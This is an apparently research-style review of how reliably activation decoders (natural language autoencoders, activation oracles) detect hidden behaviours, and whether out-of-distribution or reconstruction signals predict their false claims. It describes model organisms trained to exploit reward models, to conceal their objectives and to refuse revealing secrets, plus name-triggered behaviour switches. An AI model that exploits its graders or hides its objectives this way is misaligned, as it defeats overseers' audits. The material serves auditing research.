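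An experimenter could detect such guesses by feeding the decoder the original model's activations on the same prompt. Those activations contain the name but not the learned facts. In the example, learning the facts lowers Brazil from 80% to 77% but raises mancala from 10% to 25%, so only the mancala answer depends on what the target learned. Running the decoder with no activations would be a weaker check because it would also remove the name.

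An OOD score is unlikely to help much. The PersonaQA and Shuffled models were trained on the same names in the same kinds of text, so their activations should look about equally unusual, yet the trained decoder's accuracy fell from 33% to 4%. The score is also the same for all six answers about a person. Wrong answers may even come with less unusual activations, since a common name could produce both an ordinary activation and a strong stereotype.

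The shuffled data would suit a test of warnings because each question has two known answers, the one the target learned and the stereotyped one. An experimenter could compute a separate AUROC for stereotyped errors. If the oracle answered one question per attribute for 100 people, it would give 600 answers, of which about 84 would be right at 14% accuracy. That is enough for a first estimate, although answers about the same person are not independent. The test would also need the probability of each answer and the distance of each activation from the oracle's training data. The Fantasy results can't be used this way because they include no correct answers, and an AUROC requires some.

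### A model that exploits its graders

A hidden objective is harder to grade than a favorite food. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit reward models, the models that score answers during training. The model does whatever it predicts reward models will score highly, even when the high score is a mistake.

The model was first trained on synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes and an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal why.

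The NLA's descriptions sometimes named the Oxford paper, although the NLA trained only on generic text, without the documents about that paper. The verbalizer started as a copy of the model organism, so it had the same knowledge in its own weights. As in the reversed PersonaQA test, a description may be true of the model without coming from the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think NLA training brings out knowledge the organism already had. An auditor can use such a description to find out what the model learned, wherever the description came from, but an experimenter testing warnings needs to know whether the activation supports it.

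In the audit, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned the model, used its tools and wrote a report. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then found NLA descriptions that attributed this to known reward-model biases. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, agents with an NLA found the root cause in 12% to 15% of runs. Agents without one succeeded in less than 3%, even with other tools for reading activations. The NLA also raised the success rate of agents that could search all the training data. It gave no benefit when agents could search only the pretraining documents, because a search for "reward model" found the invented paper almost immediately. The NLA did not significantly increase the number of odd habits that agents found.

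Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports. A report passed if it established that the model knew of its biases as a documented phenomenon; a list of strange habits was not enough. Two researchers graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the rubric until the grader agreed with them. Agreement on the reports used for tuning is weak evidence that the grader is reliable on new ones. The researchers also added a clause that gives credit for evidence from the model's internals, which an earlier grader had undervalued. The clause seems fair, but it allows a persuasive NLA description to count as evidence whether or not the activation supports it.

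The layer also mattered. The successful NLA read activations from just before the middle of the model. NLAs trained on activations from two thirds of the way through the model often mentioned individual biases but did not mention reward models. Their descriptions could therefore be true and still omit the objective that explains the biases. A warning about false claims would not catch that omission. There is also no obvious reason an OOD score would rise, because each NLA was reading the layer it had trained on.

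No one has tested out-of-distribution warnings on this model organism. Such a test would need a grade for each claim, but the audit gives only one grade per report. Graders could use the list of 52 biases to grade many of the claims, by checking whether a bias that the NLA mentions is on the list. The test would also need models without the hidden objective. Every report in the audit was about the same model, so the results can't show how often an NLA would suggest this objective for a model that doesn't have it.

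Reconstruction error would be easy to include as a warning, but it may not predict errors in the descriptions. Bazzani and Mossing tested their NLAs throughout training on tasks that included naming a plausible technique for a math problem and the period of a book excerpt. Scores on these two tasks rose during the first 100 training steps and then declined, even as reconstruction kept improving. These results compare stages of training, not descriptions from one finished NLA, so reconstruction error could still help rank individual descriptions.

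### AuditBench

A single model organism may be unusually easy or hard to read. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 model organisms, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each behavior through either example conversations or synthetic documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method.

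An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model, then made ten guesses about its behavior. In one condition, it could read an activation oracle's answers about 50 fixed prompts, with five samples at every token. The oracle helped mainly with models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. In this group, the agent did better with the oracle than with ordinary chat for 8 of the 14 behaviors. For a model that was skeptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 14 of 16 runs with the oracle and 1 of 16 without it. On models with the stronger training, the agent did slightly worse on average with tools that read or change activations than with chat alone.

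The best tool overall, which did not use activations, had a second language model write openings for the target model to continue. It raised the success rate across all models from 35.5% to 58.0%. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) later reported the best results on AuditBench in *Introspection Adapters*. They trained an add-on that makes fine-tuned models describe their own behavior.

The main grade counts a run as a success if any of its ten guesses is right, even if the other nine are wrong. A second grader, which knew the planted behavior, judged whether individual oracle outputs were strong evidence of it. These judgments are closer to the labels needed to test a warning, but the grader answers "no" to both false outputs and merely vague ones. *How to train your model organism* (2026) has a similar problem. Its judge scores how relevant an oracle's description is to the true behavior,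 and the paper reports the better result from two layers. An auditor who doesn't know the behavior couldn't choose the better layer this way.

The planted behavior may also describe the model poorly. An error in the training data of the first AuditBench models caused some of them to continue past their own answer and write the user's reply. Sheshadri and colleagues found this in 20.3% of the transcripts they checked, then corrected the data and retrained the models. If a decoder had correctly reported this behavior, the grader would have marked it wrong.

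A model trained to have a hidden behavior may hardly show it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 of the smaller AuditBench models, which are based on Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show its documented behavior on more than half of the prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen3-14B. Only seven passed. Experimenters should run such a check before testing a decoder, or they may blame the decoder for missing a behavior that the model hardly has.

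In a preliminary test for AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues used something like a warning when they discarded oracle answers from token positions where a coherence score fell below 0.6. If this score reflects how well the five samples fit together, it resembles the agreement score from the secret-word tests. They did not measure how well it separated true answers from false ones. Their setup already produces repeated samples from many models, so measuring this would mainly require a grader that marks each claim as true, false or too vague to judge.

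### Activation oracles on ordinary models

Behaviors that researchers train into a model may be easier to read from its activations than behaviors that arise naturally. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that audit results can depend heavily on how the behavior was trained, and that it is unclear whether they carry over to natural behaviors. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, therefore tested oracles mostly on ordinary Qwen3-32B, using safety-relevant tasks.

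A judge classified 49.4% of the oracle's answers about the model's reasoning as generic. One frequent answer was that the model was uncertain about its calculations, which is true of almost any math problem.

Other answers were specific and wrong. When Jakkli and colleagues asked an oracle whether a model was considering alternatives in a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, it answered that the model was considering the number of eggs laid by two hens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw similar inventions in oracles they trained themselves, and suggest that an oracle builds a false answer around a cue in the question. Bauer and colleagues found that hallucinations became less common roughly in proportion to the number of activations they gave an oracle. A test of warnings should therefore use the same number of activations for every answer, because otherwise a warning could predict errors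 just by tracking that number.

Bazzani and Mossing trained against false claims in a short final phase because descriptions became vague and full of hedges when they applied the same rewards throughout.

Some errors hardly depended on the input. When asked which number the model was about to output, the oracle repeatedly answered "10" and "12", although the true answers ranged from −8369 to 2408. Repeated sampling would probably give the same numbers, so the samples could agree even when they are wrong. Jakkli and colleagues note that the true number might still have been among the oracle's more likely answers, but they did not check this.

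Another test controlled for text inversion. The model worked on puzzles that were either complete or missing a key fact, and the oracle read activations from short phrases that gave no clue which it was. It reported missing information in 59% of the complete cases and 78% of the incomplete ones. For a yes/no answer,

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1 + \text{true alarms} - \text{false alarms}}{2},$$

which gives (1 + 0.78 − 0.59)/2, or about 0.60. When the experimenters forced the model to use exactly the same words in both cases, the oracle reported missing information in 57% of the incomplete ones, and the AUROC fell to 0.49. It never correctly identified the missing fact in 54 attempts.

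Bauer and colleagues replied that near-chance results like these are largely an artifact of the oracle's habit of answering "No". Their example was the sycophancy test, on which the oracle had 50% accuracy but an AUROC of 0.83. The reply is convincing for tests that count yes/no answers. These perhaps include the one on missing information, where the gap between the scores for "Yes" and "No" might reveal more than the answers did. But it can't explain the sycophancy results of Jakkli and colleagues, which were already AUROCs. Their oracle reached 0.60 when given the model's full response. A probe on the same activations reached 0.77, but that figure is probably too high because they tested the probe on its own training examples.

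If an oracle answers "No" every time, its errors are exactly the sycophantic cases, and its lack of confidence in "No" predicts them with the same AUROC of 0.83. This warning would be of little use to an auditor, who could get better answers by moving the threshold. Experimenters should correct this bias toward one answer before they grade the answers. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) addresses a related bias by asking whether the model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment", then repeating the question with the two options reversed and comparing the scores for the two words.

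Shared knowledge also confounded a test outside PersonaQA. Jakkli and colleagues used an oracle to test whether Qwen was hiding information about topics censored in China. The oracle detected censorship in 5 of 9 cases with activations and 7 of 9 without them. Nine cases are too few to show that activations made the oracle less accurate, but it evidently didn't need them, since it started as a copy of Qwen and already knew the censored facts.

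Experimenters can get labels for a hidden motive without fine-tuning by running the model twice. Bazzani and Mossing prompted Qwen3-8B with 30 multiple-choice questions with the right option marked, followed by one with a wrong option marked. If Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the misleading mark and ran it again to see whether the answer changed. A judge then had to tell from the NLA's description whether the mark had caused the error. The labels come directly from the model's behavior, but neither longer training nor a better NLA recipe improved the results much. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise. If so, the NLA can only guess, and no warning could reliably identify which guesses are wrong.

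## Reading activations the decoder was not trained on

An OOD warning can predict decoding errors only if its score picks out unfamiliar activations and decoders misread those activations more often than familiar ones. Good evidence supports the first condition, but the second is much less certain because in several experiments decoders read unfamiliar activations well or failed on familiar ones.

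### Detecting a planted behavior

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, tested whether anomaly detectors flag when a language model switches to a different way of answering. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B on sets of questions, such as whether a city's population exceeds a given number. The model learned to answer accurately when the prompt contained a name from one list, such as Alice, and to follow a rule that is only sometimes right when the prompt contained a name from another list, such as Bob.

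The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with Alice-type names. They then scored hard questions with new names from both lists. The table gives their AUROCs for separating Bob-type prompts from Alice-type ones, averaged over ten sets of questions.

| Detector | All questions | Both rules give the same answer | The rules give different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.871 | 0.866 | 0.856 |
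| Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.841 | 0.807 |
| Quantum entropy | 0.936 | 0.926 | 0.964 |

The local outlier factor compares how isolated an activation is with how isolated its nearest neighbors are. Quantum entropy extends the Mahalanobis distance by detecting directions in which the test activations vary unusually. This requires a batch of test activations, so the method can't flag the first suspicious one as it arrives.

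The averages hide large differences between the sets. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of at least 0.988 on seven of the ten sets, which leaves an average of only about 0.6 for the other three. Another problem with one of those three is that over 95% of its easy questions had the answer "true" and over 95% of its hard ones had the answer "false".

These figures measure how well the detectors recognize the Bob-type prompts, so they would be misleading as a measure of error detection. The unreliable rule is right when both rules give the same answer, but the Mahalanobis distance flags those prompts about as well as the ones where the rule is wrong. Harmless changes can also raise the score. On the population questions, ordinary hard examples lay apart from the easy ones in activation space, even though the model was answering them normally.

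Other work also suggests that shift is detectable. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) reports that Mahalanobis distance was the strongest baseline overall across seven kinds of failure in MAAD, a benchmark for detecting misaligned behavior. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, a linear probe distinguished the original Qwen3-8B from copies hiding five different words. Its accuracy was at least 98% in every condition, even when the prompt was a question such as "What is the square root of 144?", and it always classified the original model correctly. Unlike an OOD score, though, the probe was trained on labeled examples from every model.

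### NLAs on fine-tuned models

*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* applies released NLAs, without further training, to twelve models, three for each of four base models. Each of the twelve hides the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". Before they reply, the three models with the same base process identical text, which contains none of these words. The table gives the share of token positions in that text where the NLA's description named a secret word.

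| Base model | Model's own word | Another model's word |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.2% | 2.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 25.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.5% | 0.3% |

Text inversion can't explain this, since the same text led to three different answers. The NLAs must have read something that fine-tuning put into the activations, even though they were never trained on a fine-tuned model.

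At one position in a prompt asking for the secret word, the description for the "moon" model mentioned the moon and "opposite of the sun". At the same position, the descriptions for the other two models mentioned a ship and snow. But all three descriptions also mentioned trivia or definitions that were not in the prompt.

The experiment does not show that fine-tuning leaves the error rate unchanged. The original models have no secret word, so there is no accuracy on familiar activations to compare with, and nobody graded the rest of each description. Three words are also a small sample. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, which uses more words, the descriptions often falsely mentioned "song" as well as "book".

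Activation oracles also transfer to fine-tuned models. Besides the models with one-word secrets, Karvonen and colleagues tested a version of Llama-3.3-70B that receives extra instructions in encoded form and follows them without revealing them. Their oracle identified these instructions 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method of reading the model's internals.

In ten of twelve combinations of model and task, the oracle did best when trained on the full mixture of data, even though all of it came from the original models. Accuracy on fine-tuned models therefore depends partly on which tasks the decoder was trained on, and a distance computed from the activations alone may not capture that.

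### Other layers and averaged activations

A decoder can read a layer it was not trained on more reliably than the one it was trained on. Bazzani and Mossing applied their layer-24 NLA for Qwen3-8B to activations from other layers of models with secret words. For six of the words ("snow", "ship", "moon", "jump", "smile" and "flag"), the NLA recovered the secret more reliably from earlier layers than from layer 24.

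Bazzani and Mossing picked these six from a set of twenty models, so the result doesn't show that earlier layers are better on average. But it shows that, for particular secrets, a warning based on unfamiliar layers can flag the more accurate readings. A likely reason is that the target model represents some words most clearly in its earlier layers. Activations from nearby layers may also be similar enough for the NLA to interpret, because each layer adds to the vector it receives.

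They then trained an NLA that receives layers 8 to 35 together, so none of these layers is unfamiliar to it. It recovered the six words more often than the original NLA and did about as well or better on their other tests. This NLA may be more useful to an auditor than a warning about unfamiliar layers, because it gives the decoder the missing information.

An ordinary NLA also never receives averages of neighboring activations in training. Bazzani and Mossing averaged over windows of different widths to reduce the number of descriptions an auditor would need. Recovery of secret words fell steadily as the window widened, because the descriptions mention the word mainly at the start of the assistant's turn and averaging dilutes it.

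A second test had the opposite result. Qwen had to look something up with a broken tool, and the experimenters kept the cases where it made up an answer without admitting it. The NLA's descriptions revealed this more often as the window widened, until the window extended past the made-up text. In both tests, averages over wider windows were less like single activations, but the results depended on how many of the averaged tokens carried the information. Results also varied a lot between training runs, so the general pattern is more reliable than any exact window width.

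### How far fine-tuning moved the activations

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* allows a rough comparison of shift with accuracy. For each fine-tuned model, it reports the distance between the model's average layer-18 activation and that of the original Qwen3-8B on the same prompts. This distance is a crude measure of how unfamiliar the activations are to an oracle trained on the original model. The paper also reports how often that oracle named the secret word.

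The values in the next table are averages over the five secret words. They cover two kinds of model, both trained without extra chat data. One kind gives hints freely, and the other also refuses attempts to extract the word.

| What the target model does | Hinting models: shift | Hinting models: oracle correct | Refusing models: shift | Refusing models: oracle correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to a request for a hint | 30.0 | 94% | 26.5 | 44% |
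| Responds to a request to think of the word silently | 34.9 | 82% | 25.9 | 20% |
| Responds to attempts to extract the word | 34.8 | 74% | 30.1 | 0% |
| Gives a fixed neutral reply | 21.4 | 68% | 17.3 | 2% |
| Answers an unrelated question | 9.8 | 0% | 18.7 | 0% |

At a shift of about 30, the oracle was right 94% of the time in one group and never in another. Using the shift as the warning and weighting the ten groups equally gives an AUROC of about 0.21, which means correct answers usually came with larger shifts than wrong ones. Excluding the unrelated questions, where nothing prompts the target model to represent the word, raises the AUROC only to 0.32. An auditor who rejected the answers with the largest shifts would mostly have rejected correct ones.

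The secret is probably part of the shift. When the target model is using the word, its activations move further from the original model's and give the oracle more to read. But other changes, such as the tendency to refuse, also move the activations without making the word readable.

Shifts of similar size can contain very different information. The experimenters converted each average shift into a ranking of the 151,936 tokens in the model's vocabulary. For hinting models asked for a hint, four of the five secret words ranked in the top 25. When refusing models faced attempts to extract the word, every secret word ranked below 38,000th.

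This comparison shows that a larger shift can go with fewer errors, but it does not test the Mahalanobis distance. It uses one average per group, treats all directions alike, and includes differences between the two models' replies. A score for individual activations might predict errors better within each group.

### Oracles that stop reporting a familiar concept

In this paper, oracles became worse at naming a model's secret when they were trained on a model with the same secret. The training questions and method stayed the same, and only the source of the activations changed. If unfamiliar activations were the main problem, training an oracle on the model under investigation should have helped. The table gives the accuracy of three kinds of oracle on the hinting models.

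| What the target model does | Oracle trained on the original model | Oracle trained on a different secret | Oracle trained on the same secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to a request for a hint | 94% | 71% | 35% |
| Responds to a request to think of the word silently | 82% | 51% | 18% |
| Responds to attempts to extract the word | 74% | 50% | 18% |
| Gives a fixed neutral reply | 68% | 4% | 0% |

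The results seem to show two separate drops in the oracle's performance. Training on any secret-word model made the oracle worse, and training on a model with the same secret made it even worse. The paper emphasizes the second drop, but the first is also large, especially with neutral replies.

The effect was much smaller for other target models. When half of a hinting model's fine-tuning data was ordinary chat, accuracy after a request for a hint was 78%, 73% and 66% for the three kinds of oracle. For refusing models trained without chat data, accuracy was 44%, 39% and 37%. These models all share one base model and use only five words, so it is unclear how often the problem would arise in a real audit.

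The experimenters also trained a model to hide both "leaf" and "moon" and gave the same activations to different oracles. When this model responded to a request for a hint, the oracles assigned these average probabilities:

| Oracle trained on | "leaf" | "moon" |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 6.0% | 32.0% |
| A model hiding "leaf" | 1.1% | 23.9% |
| A model hiding "moon" | 6.9% | 14.3% |

Each retrained oracle mainly lost the word from its own training model. No OOD score could reveal this difference, because both words come from the same activation.

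The information was still present inside the retrained oracles. When the target model had been asked for a hint, a linear probe on the oracles' late layers identified which of the five words it was hiding about 93% of the time, compared with 94% for the original oracle. This isn't conclusive by itself, because the probe might be recognizing each fine-tuned model rather than its word. But removing the oracle's fine-tuning from layers 18 to 23 also partly reversed the loss, raising the average probability of the secret word by a factor of 1.5 to 3 for all five words.

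One plausible explanation is that the oracle learned to ignore the trace that the target model's secret leaves in many of that model's activations. The training questions are never about the secret, so the trace doesn't help the oracle choose between answers.

The Mahalanobis distance would discount the trace in a similar way. Suppose that fine-tuning adds the same vector $s$ to every activation, so that an original activation $x$ becomes $x + s$. For an oracle trained on the original model, with mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the average squared distance of the new activations is

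$$\mathbb{E}\big[d^2(x+s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[d^2(x)\big] + s^\top \Sigma^{-1} s.$$

For an oracle trained on the fine-tuned model, the mean is $\mu_0 + s$ and the covariance is still $\Sigma$. Subtracting the new mean removes $s$, so the extra term disappears. The score is therefore lower for the oracle trained on the same secret, which is the one more likely to miss it. Real fine-tuning is more complicated than adding one vector, but any part of the change that is constant across the training activations cancels the same way.

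### Thirteen signals from the target model

*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* also provides the largest comparison of low-compute signals with NLA descriptions. An NLA takes far longer to describe every token than the target model takes to process the text, so an auditor needs to choose which tokens to describe. The paper compares thirteen signals, all computed from a single run of the target model, with 4.7 million descriptions.

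The descriptions came from secret-word models and from three other data sets, two on attempts to hijack a model's instructions and one on lying. A judge read each description on its own and decided whether it was about the matter under investigation. Here an AUROC above 0.5 means relevant descriptions tend to come from positions with higher signals. A value below 0.5 is also informative if the auditor knows to reverse the signal.

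With every signal turned in its better direction, the median AUROC over all signals, models and data sets was 0.584. The highest was 0.796, on a secret-word model. The secret-word results are:

| Signal | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improbability of the current token | 0.522 | 0.504 | 0.571 | 0.491 |
| Uncertainty about the next token | 0.566 | 0.557 | 0.604 | 0.522 |
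| Unevenness of that uncertainty | 0.551 | 0.601 | 0.622 | 0.535 |
| Change in the prediction | 0.499 | 0.500 | 0.402 | 0.515 |
| Attention to the supplied text | 0.397 | 0.485 | 0.545 | 0.545 |
| Attention away from the first tokens | 0.598 | 0.498 | 0.428 | 0.552 |
| Disagreement in attention | 0.557 | 0.514 | 0.440 | 0.568 |
| Attention away from both the first tokens and the supplied text | 0.699 | 0.596 | 0.530 | 0.622 |
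| Change from the previous token, final layer | 0.527 | 0.579 | 0.519 | 0.549 |
| Activation length | 0.381 | 0.483 | 0.416 | 0.690 |
| Size of the largest channel | 0.767 | 0.674 | 0.572 | 0.681 |
| Share held by the dominant channels | 0.796 | 0.681 | 0.651 | 0.703 |
| Change from the previous token, NLA's layer | 0.326 | 0.374 | 0.354 | 0.723 |
| *Chat structure, for comparison* | *0.850* | *0.850* | *0.831* | *0.904* |

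A channel is one of the numbers in an activation, and the dominant channels are the few that are usually much larger than the rest. Attention is the mechanism a model uses to draw information from earlier tokens.

None of the last five signals in the table compares an activation with the NLA's training data, although, like an OOD score, they come from activations and give one value per position. Activation length, for instance, is measured relative to the median length in the data under study.

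A signal can reverse direction between models or data sets. Activations with larger norms went with more mentions of the secret on Llama but fewer on Qwen. On Qwen, the share held by the dominant channels had an AUROC of 0.796 for secret words but 0.261 for one of the hijacking data sets, so a rule carried over from the first to the second would do much worse than chance.

Combining pairs of signals helped when the researchers could calibrate the combination on the same base model. When they instead chose a pair using three base models and applied it to the fourth, the average AUROC within secret-word conversations was 0.647, lower than for a single signal chosen the same way.

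The token a signal ranked highest was not always a useful choice, even when the signal had a good AUROC. The share held by the dominant channels was the best signal on three of the four base models, but in every conversation it was highest at a token where these channels have enormous values almost regardless of the text, such as the first token. The descriptions of those tokens never passed the judge.

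The baseline in the last row predicts relevance without using activations. It uses the token's position and its role in the conversation, such as whether it belongs to the user's message or the assistant's reply. It beat every signal on the secret-word models. An OOD score would have to beat this baseline too, or it might only be distinguishing parts of a conversation.

### Relevance and correctness

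The judge in this study was not shown the conversation, so it could not tell whether a description was true. On the lying data, a description that attributed deception to an honest model could count as relevant. In one of the hijacking data sets, the prompts tell the model to protect an access code, and a description of the model obeying that instruction could count as relevant without any attack. Relevant descriptions were less common in conversations where an attack had succeeded than in the others.

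For secret words, a description's relevance is much closer to its correctness. The judge accepted 98% of the descriptions that contained the secret word, and 88% to 93% of the descriptions it accepted contained the word. These columns therefore measure how well the signals predict that an NLA's description will contain the secret word.

Predicting whether a description names the secret is still different from predicting whether it makes false claims. The NLA did not name the secret at most positions, and those descriptions would count as failures even if they accurately covered the nearby text. A description that named the secret would count as a success even if everything else in it was invented. The signals may help an auditor find the secret, but their AUROCs don't measure how well they would flag confabulations.

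### Direct evidence on OOD scores

No published study appears to have tested whether warnings based on Mahalanobis distance, density or nearest neighbors predict errors in decoded answers or descriptions. To detect shifts, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) uses the Mahalanobis distance, the local outlier factor and the probability density from a normalizing flow, a network that learns how normal activations are distributed. Any of these scores could serve as a warning for a decoder.

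*Revisiting JBShield* also mentions PALE, which applies a version of the Mahalanobis distance to a language model's activations to detect hallucination. This is closer to error detection, but the errors are in the language model's output, and a decoder can misread an activation even when that output is entirely true.

The closest experimental design comes from software security. *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* (2026) measures how far a piece of code lies from its nearest neighbors in the training data. It divides the test samples into ten equal groups by distance and compares their error rates. It also uses distances computed with one model to rank the errors of another, with the second model's confidence as the baseline. It analyzes each kind of shift separately, which guards against a score that only separates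 easy data from hard data.

The design uses nearest neighbors because the training data form several clusters. An oracle's training activations may also form clusters, since they come from three layers and several kinds of text. Suppose that half of a decoder's training activations lie near −10 on some direction and half near +10. Their mean is 0, so an activation at 0 looks ordinary by Mahalanobis distance, even though the decoder has never received anything like it. A nearest-neighbor score would flag it. If a Mahalanobis warning failed to predict decoding errors, other OOD scores might still predict them.

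## False claims about ordinary text

Released NLAs are trained on activations from a single layer of a language model processing general web text. Activations from similar text at the same layer are about as familiar as an NLA's input can get, and the NLA's claims can be checked against the text. Most of what NLAs assert about such text still has no support in it. Unfamiliar activations therefore can't be the main cause of these unsupported claims, so an OOD score has little to detect. Reconstruction error is the more natural candidate for a warning, since NLA training already computes it for every description.

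### Checking each claim against the text

Lek and colleagues took 1,344 texts from twelve classification data sets and had NLAs describe the target model's activation at the last token of each. A judge model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, split every description into claims and labeled each as supported, contradicted or unsupported by the text. It had to quote the passage that supported or contradicted a claim. It skipped predictions about how the text would continue and claims about the target model's hidden computation, because neither can be checked against the text.

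| Released NLA for | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Share of the description's tokens in such claims |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 74.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 67.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 55.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 56.9% |

Three more NLAs that they trained themselves with the standard recipe scored between 78% and 84%.

The test text about Jonn Hart's stage name doesn't perfectly match the training data. It is a single sentence, while Lek and colleagues trained their own NLAs on web documents of at least 128 tokens. But *Train the Model, Not the Reader* examined the same Qwen NLA on web text like its training data, and at least 316 of the 1,517 claims there were false.

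Nobody has computed an OOD score for these activations. Developers usually set the threshold for such a score to accept nearly all familiar inputs. If it accepts 95% of them, and false claims are spread evenly across the activations, then 95% of the false claims will receive no warning. The score could flag more of them if the errors were concentrated in less typical activations, but it would still give every claim in a description the same value.

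The high error rate makes it hard for any warning to screen out enough unsupported claims. Suppose an auditor of the Llama NLA wants no more than 10% of the trusted claims to be unsupported. The odds that a claim is supported are 0.236/0.764, or about 0.31, before filtering and must be at least 0.9/0.1, or 9, afterward. The warning must let supported claims through about 29 times as often as unsupported ones to achieve this. For the Qwen NLA, the factor is about 113. In the secret-word test, the filter that kept only repeated answers let correct answers through about 19 times as often as wrong ones.

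The descriptions are still useful. When a second judge saw only the description, it picked the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time and answered 79% to 86% of the classification questions correctly. A description can contain invented names and quotations but still get the topic, style and last few words roughly right, which is enough for these tasks.

### Unsupported by the text and false about the model

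The 76% to 93% figures are not error rates for reading the activation, because the target model may itself make associations that the text never mentions, as it perhaps did with the Korean royal annals. Claims that contradict the text are stronger evidence of error, but the published rates combine them with claims that are merely unsupported by it.

Some errors don't depend on this distinction. The Jonn Hart description gave several incompatible real names for one person, so most of them must be wrong. It also seems unlikely that a model would hold so many specific associations that its input doesn't suggest. Dingeto tested how much detail the Qwen activations contain by training linear probes on them. The probes recovered specific facts from the text only about 6% of the time after a correction for chance, compared with about 18% for the text's general subject. Dingeto concluded from these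 results that this NLA's main problem is a storage gap.

The same pattern appears in larger models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 was correct more often about a text's themes than about names, quotations and other details. They sensibly recommend reading descriptions for their themes. This advice is already a crude warning based on the answer, since it treats more specific claims as riskier. A more elaborate warning should have to predict errors better than this one, because otherwise it may only be separating vague claims from specific ones.

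### Confabulation as training improves reconstruction

If reconstruction error were a good sign of falsehood, one might expect training that reduces the error to reduce confabulation too. Lek and colleagues found the opposite. At regular points in training they combined the share of unsupported claims, $R$, with the number of writing defects per description, $D$, such as unfinished or contradictory sentences:

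$$I(t) = \frac12\left[\frac{R(t)}{R(0)} + \frac{D(t)}{D(0)}\right]$$

The index begins at 1 after the warm start. It rose as the fraction of variance explained (FVE) rose, with correlations of 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus, an open Swiss model. Half of the index measures bad writing, so these correlations are weaker evidence about false claims than they appear. The share of unsupported claims on its own also rose, by up to 11 percentage points.

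Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, by contrast, found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat in their NLAs for Claude models. The two teams used different target models and judges, so it isn't clear which result is more typical. Better reconstruction didn't bring fewer false claims in either case.

However, these results compare stages of training, so the descriptions with the lowest errors within one finished NLA could still be the most accurate. Testing this requires changing or grading individual descriptions.

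### Deleting a claim or changing it

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the reconstructor could help identify individual false claims. Claude Haiku 4.5 extracted the checkable claims from each description and marked them true or false. The researchers then deleted one claim at a time and measured how much the reconstruction error rose. If the reconstructor relies mainly on true claims, deleting a false one should raise the error only slightly, so a small rise could indicate that a claim is false.

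On average, deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text did more damage than deleting unrelated ones. But both trends were noisy, and the researchers call the reconstructor "only a weak per-claim verifier". They don't report an AUROC. The second trend also suggests that the false claims hardest for a reader to spot, those that fit the text's theme, are harder for this test to catch too, because deleting them has an effect closer to that of deleting true claims.

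Dingeto audited the Qwen NLA with the claim-flip test from the story experiments, which changes claims instead of deleting them. Another language model replaced one specific detail at a time. The unedited descriptions had an average reconstruction score of 0.84, but the reconstruction depended on very few of their details. Of the 1,517 claims, 4.2% were grounded at a threshold of 0.02, 2.1% at 0.05 and 1.6% at 0.10.

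These figures are lower bounds, because the reconstruction score is not very sensitive. In a control where the activation was known to contain a topic, a related test based on the same score recovered the topic only 28% of the time. But random variation in the score is too small to explain the grounded claims.

Even in the best case, such a test would make a weak warning. Suppose that 152 of the 1,517 claims are true, and that all 32 claims that are grounded at the middle threshold are among them. An auditor who trusts the grounded claims then makes no mistakes but misses 120 true claims, which get the same warning as the false ones. The AUROC is

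$$\frac12 + \frac12\cdot\frac{32}{152} \approx 0.61.$$

If some grounded claims are false, as in the stories, it is lower.

It may seem odd that a description can reconstruct an activation so well when hardly any of its details matter. Dingeto rewrote whole descriptions to find out which words the reconstructor relies on:

| Change to the description | Reconstruction score kept |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 89% |
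| Replace words with synonyms | 83% |
| Mask function words such as "the" and "of" | 85% |
| Shuffle the words | 37% |
| Mask content words | 4% |

The content words matter a great deal together, but almost none of the tested details matters alone. One likely reason is that the details overlap. If five phrases in a description all point to a university event, changing the university's name leaves the other four intact. A small drop is therefore weak evidence that a claim is false, because changing a true claim that repeats the theme would also cause a small drop.

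The descriptions also do more than repeat the input. When Dingeto gave the reconstructor the original text instead of the description, the score was only 0.27, partly because the reconstructor had been trained on text in the style of NLA descriptions.

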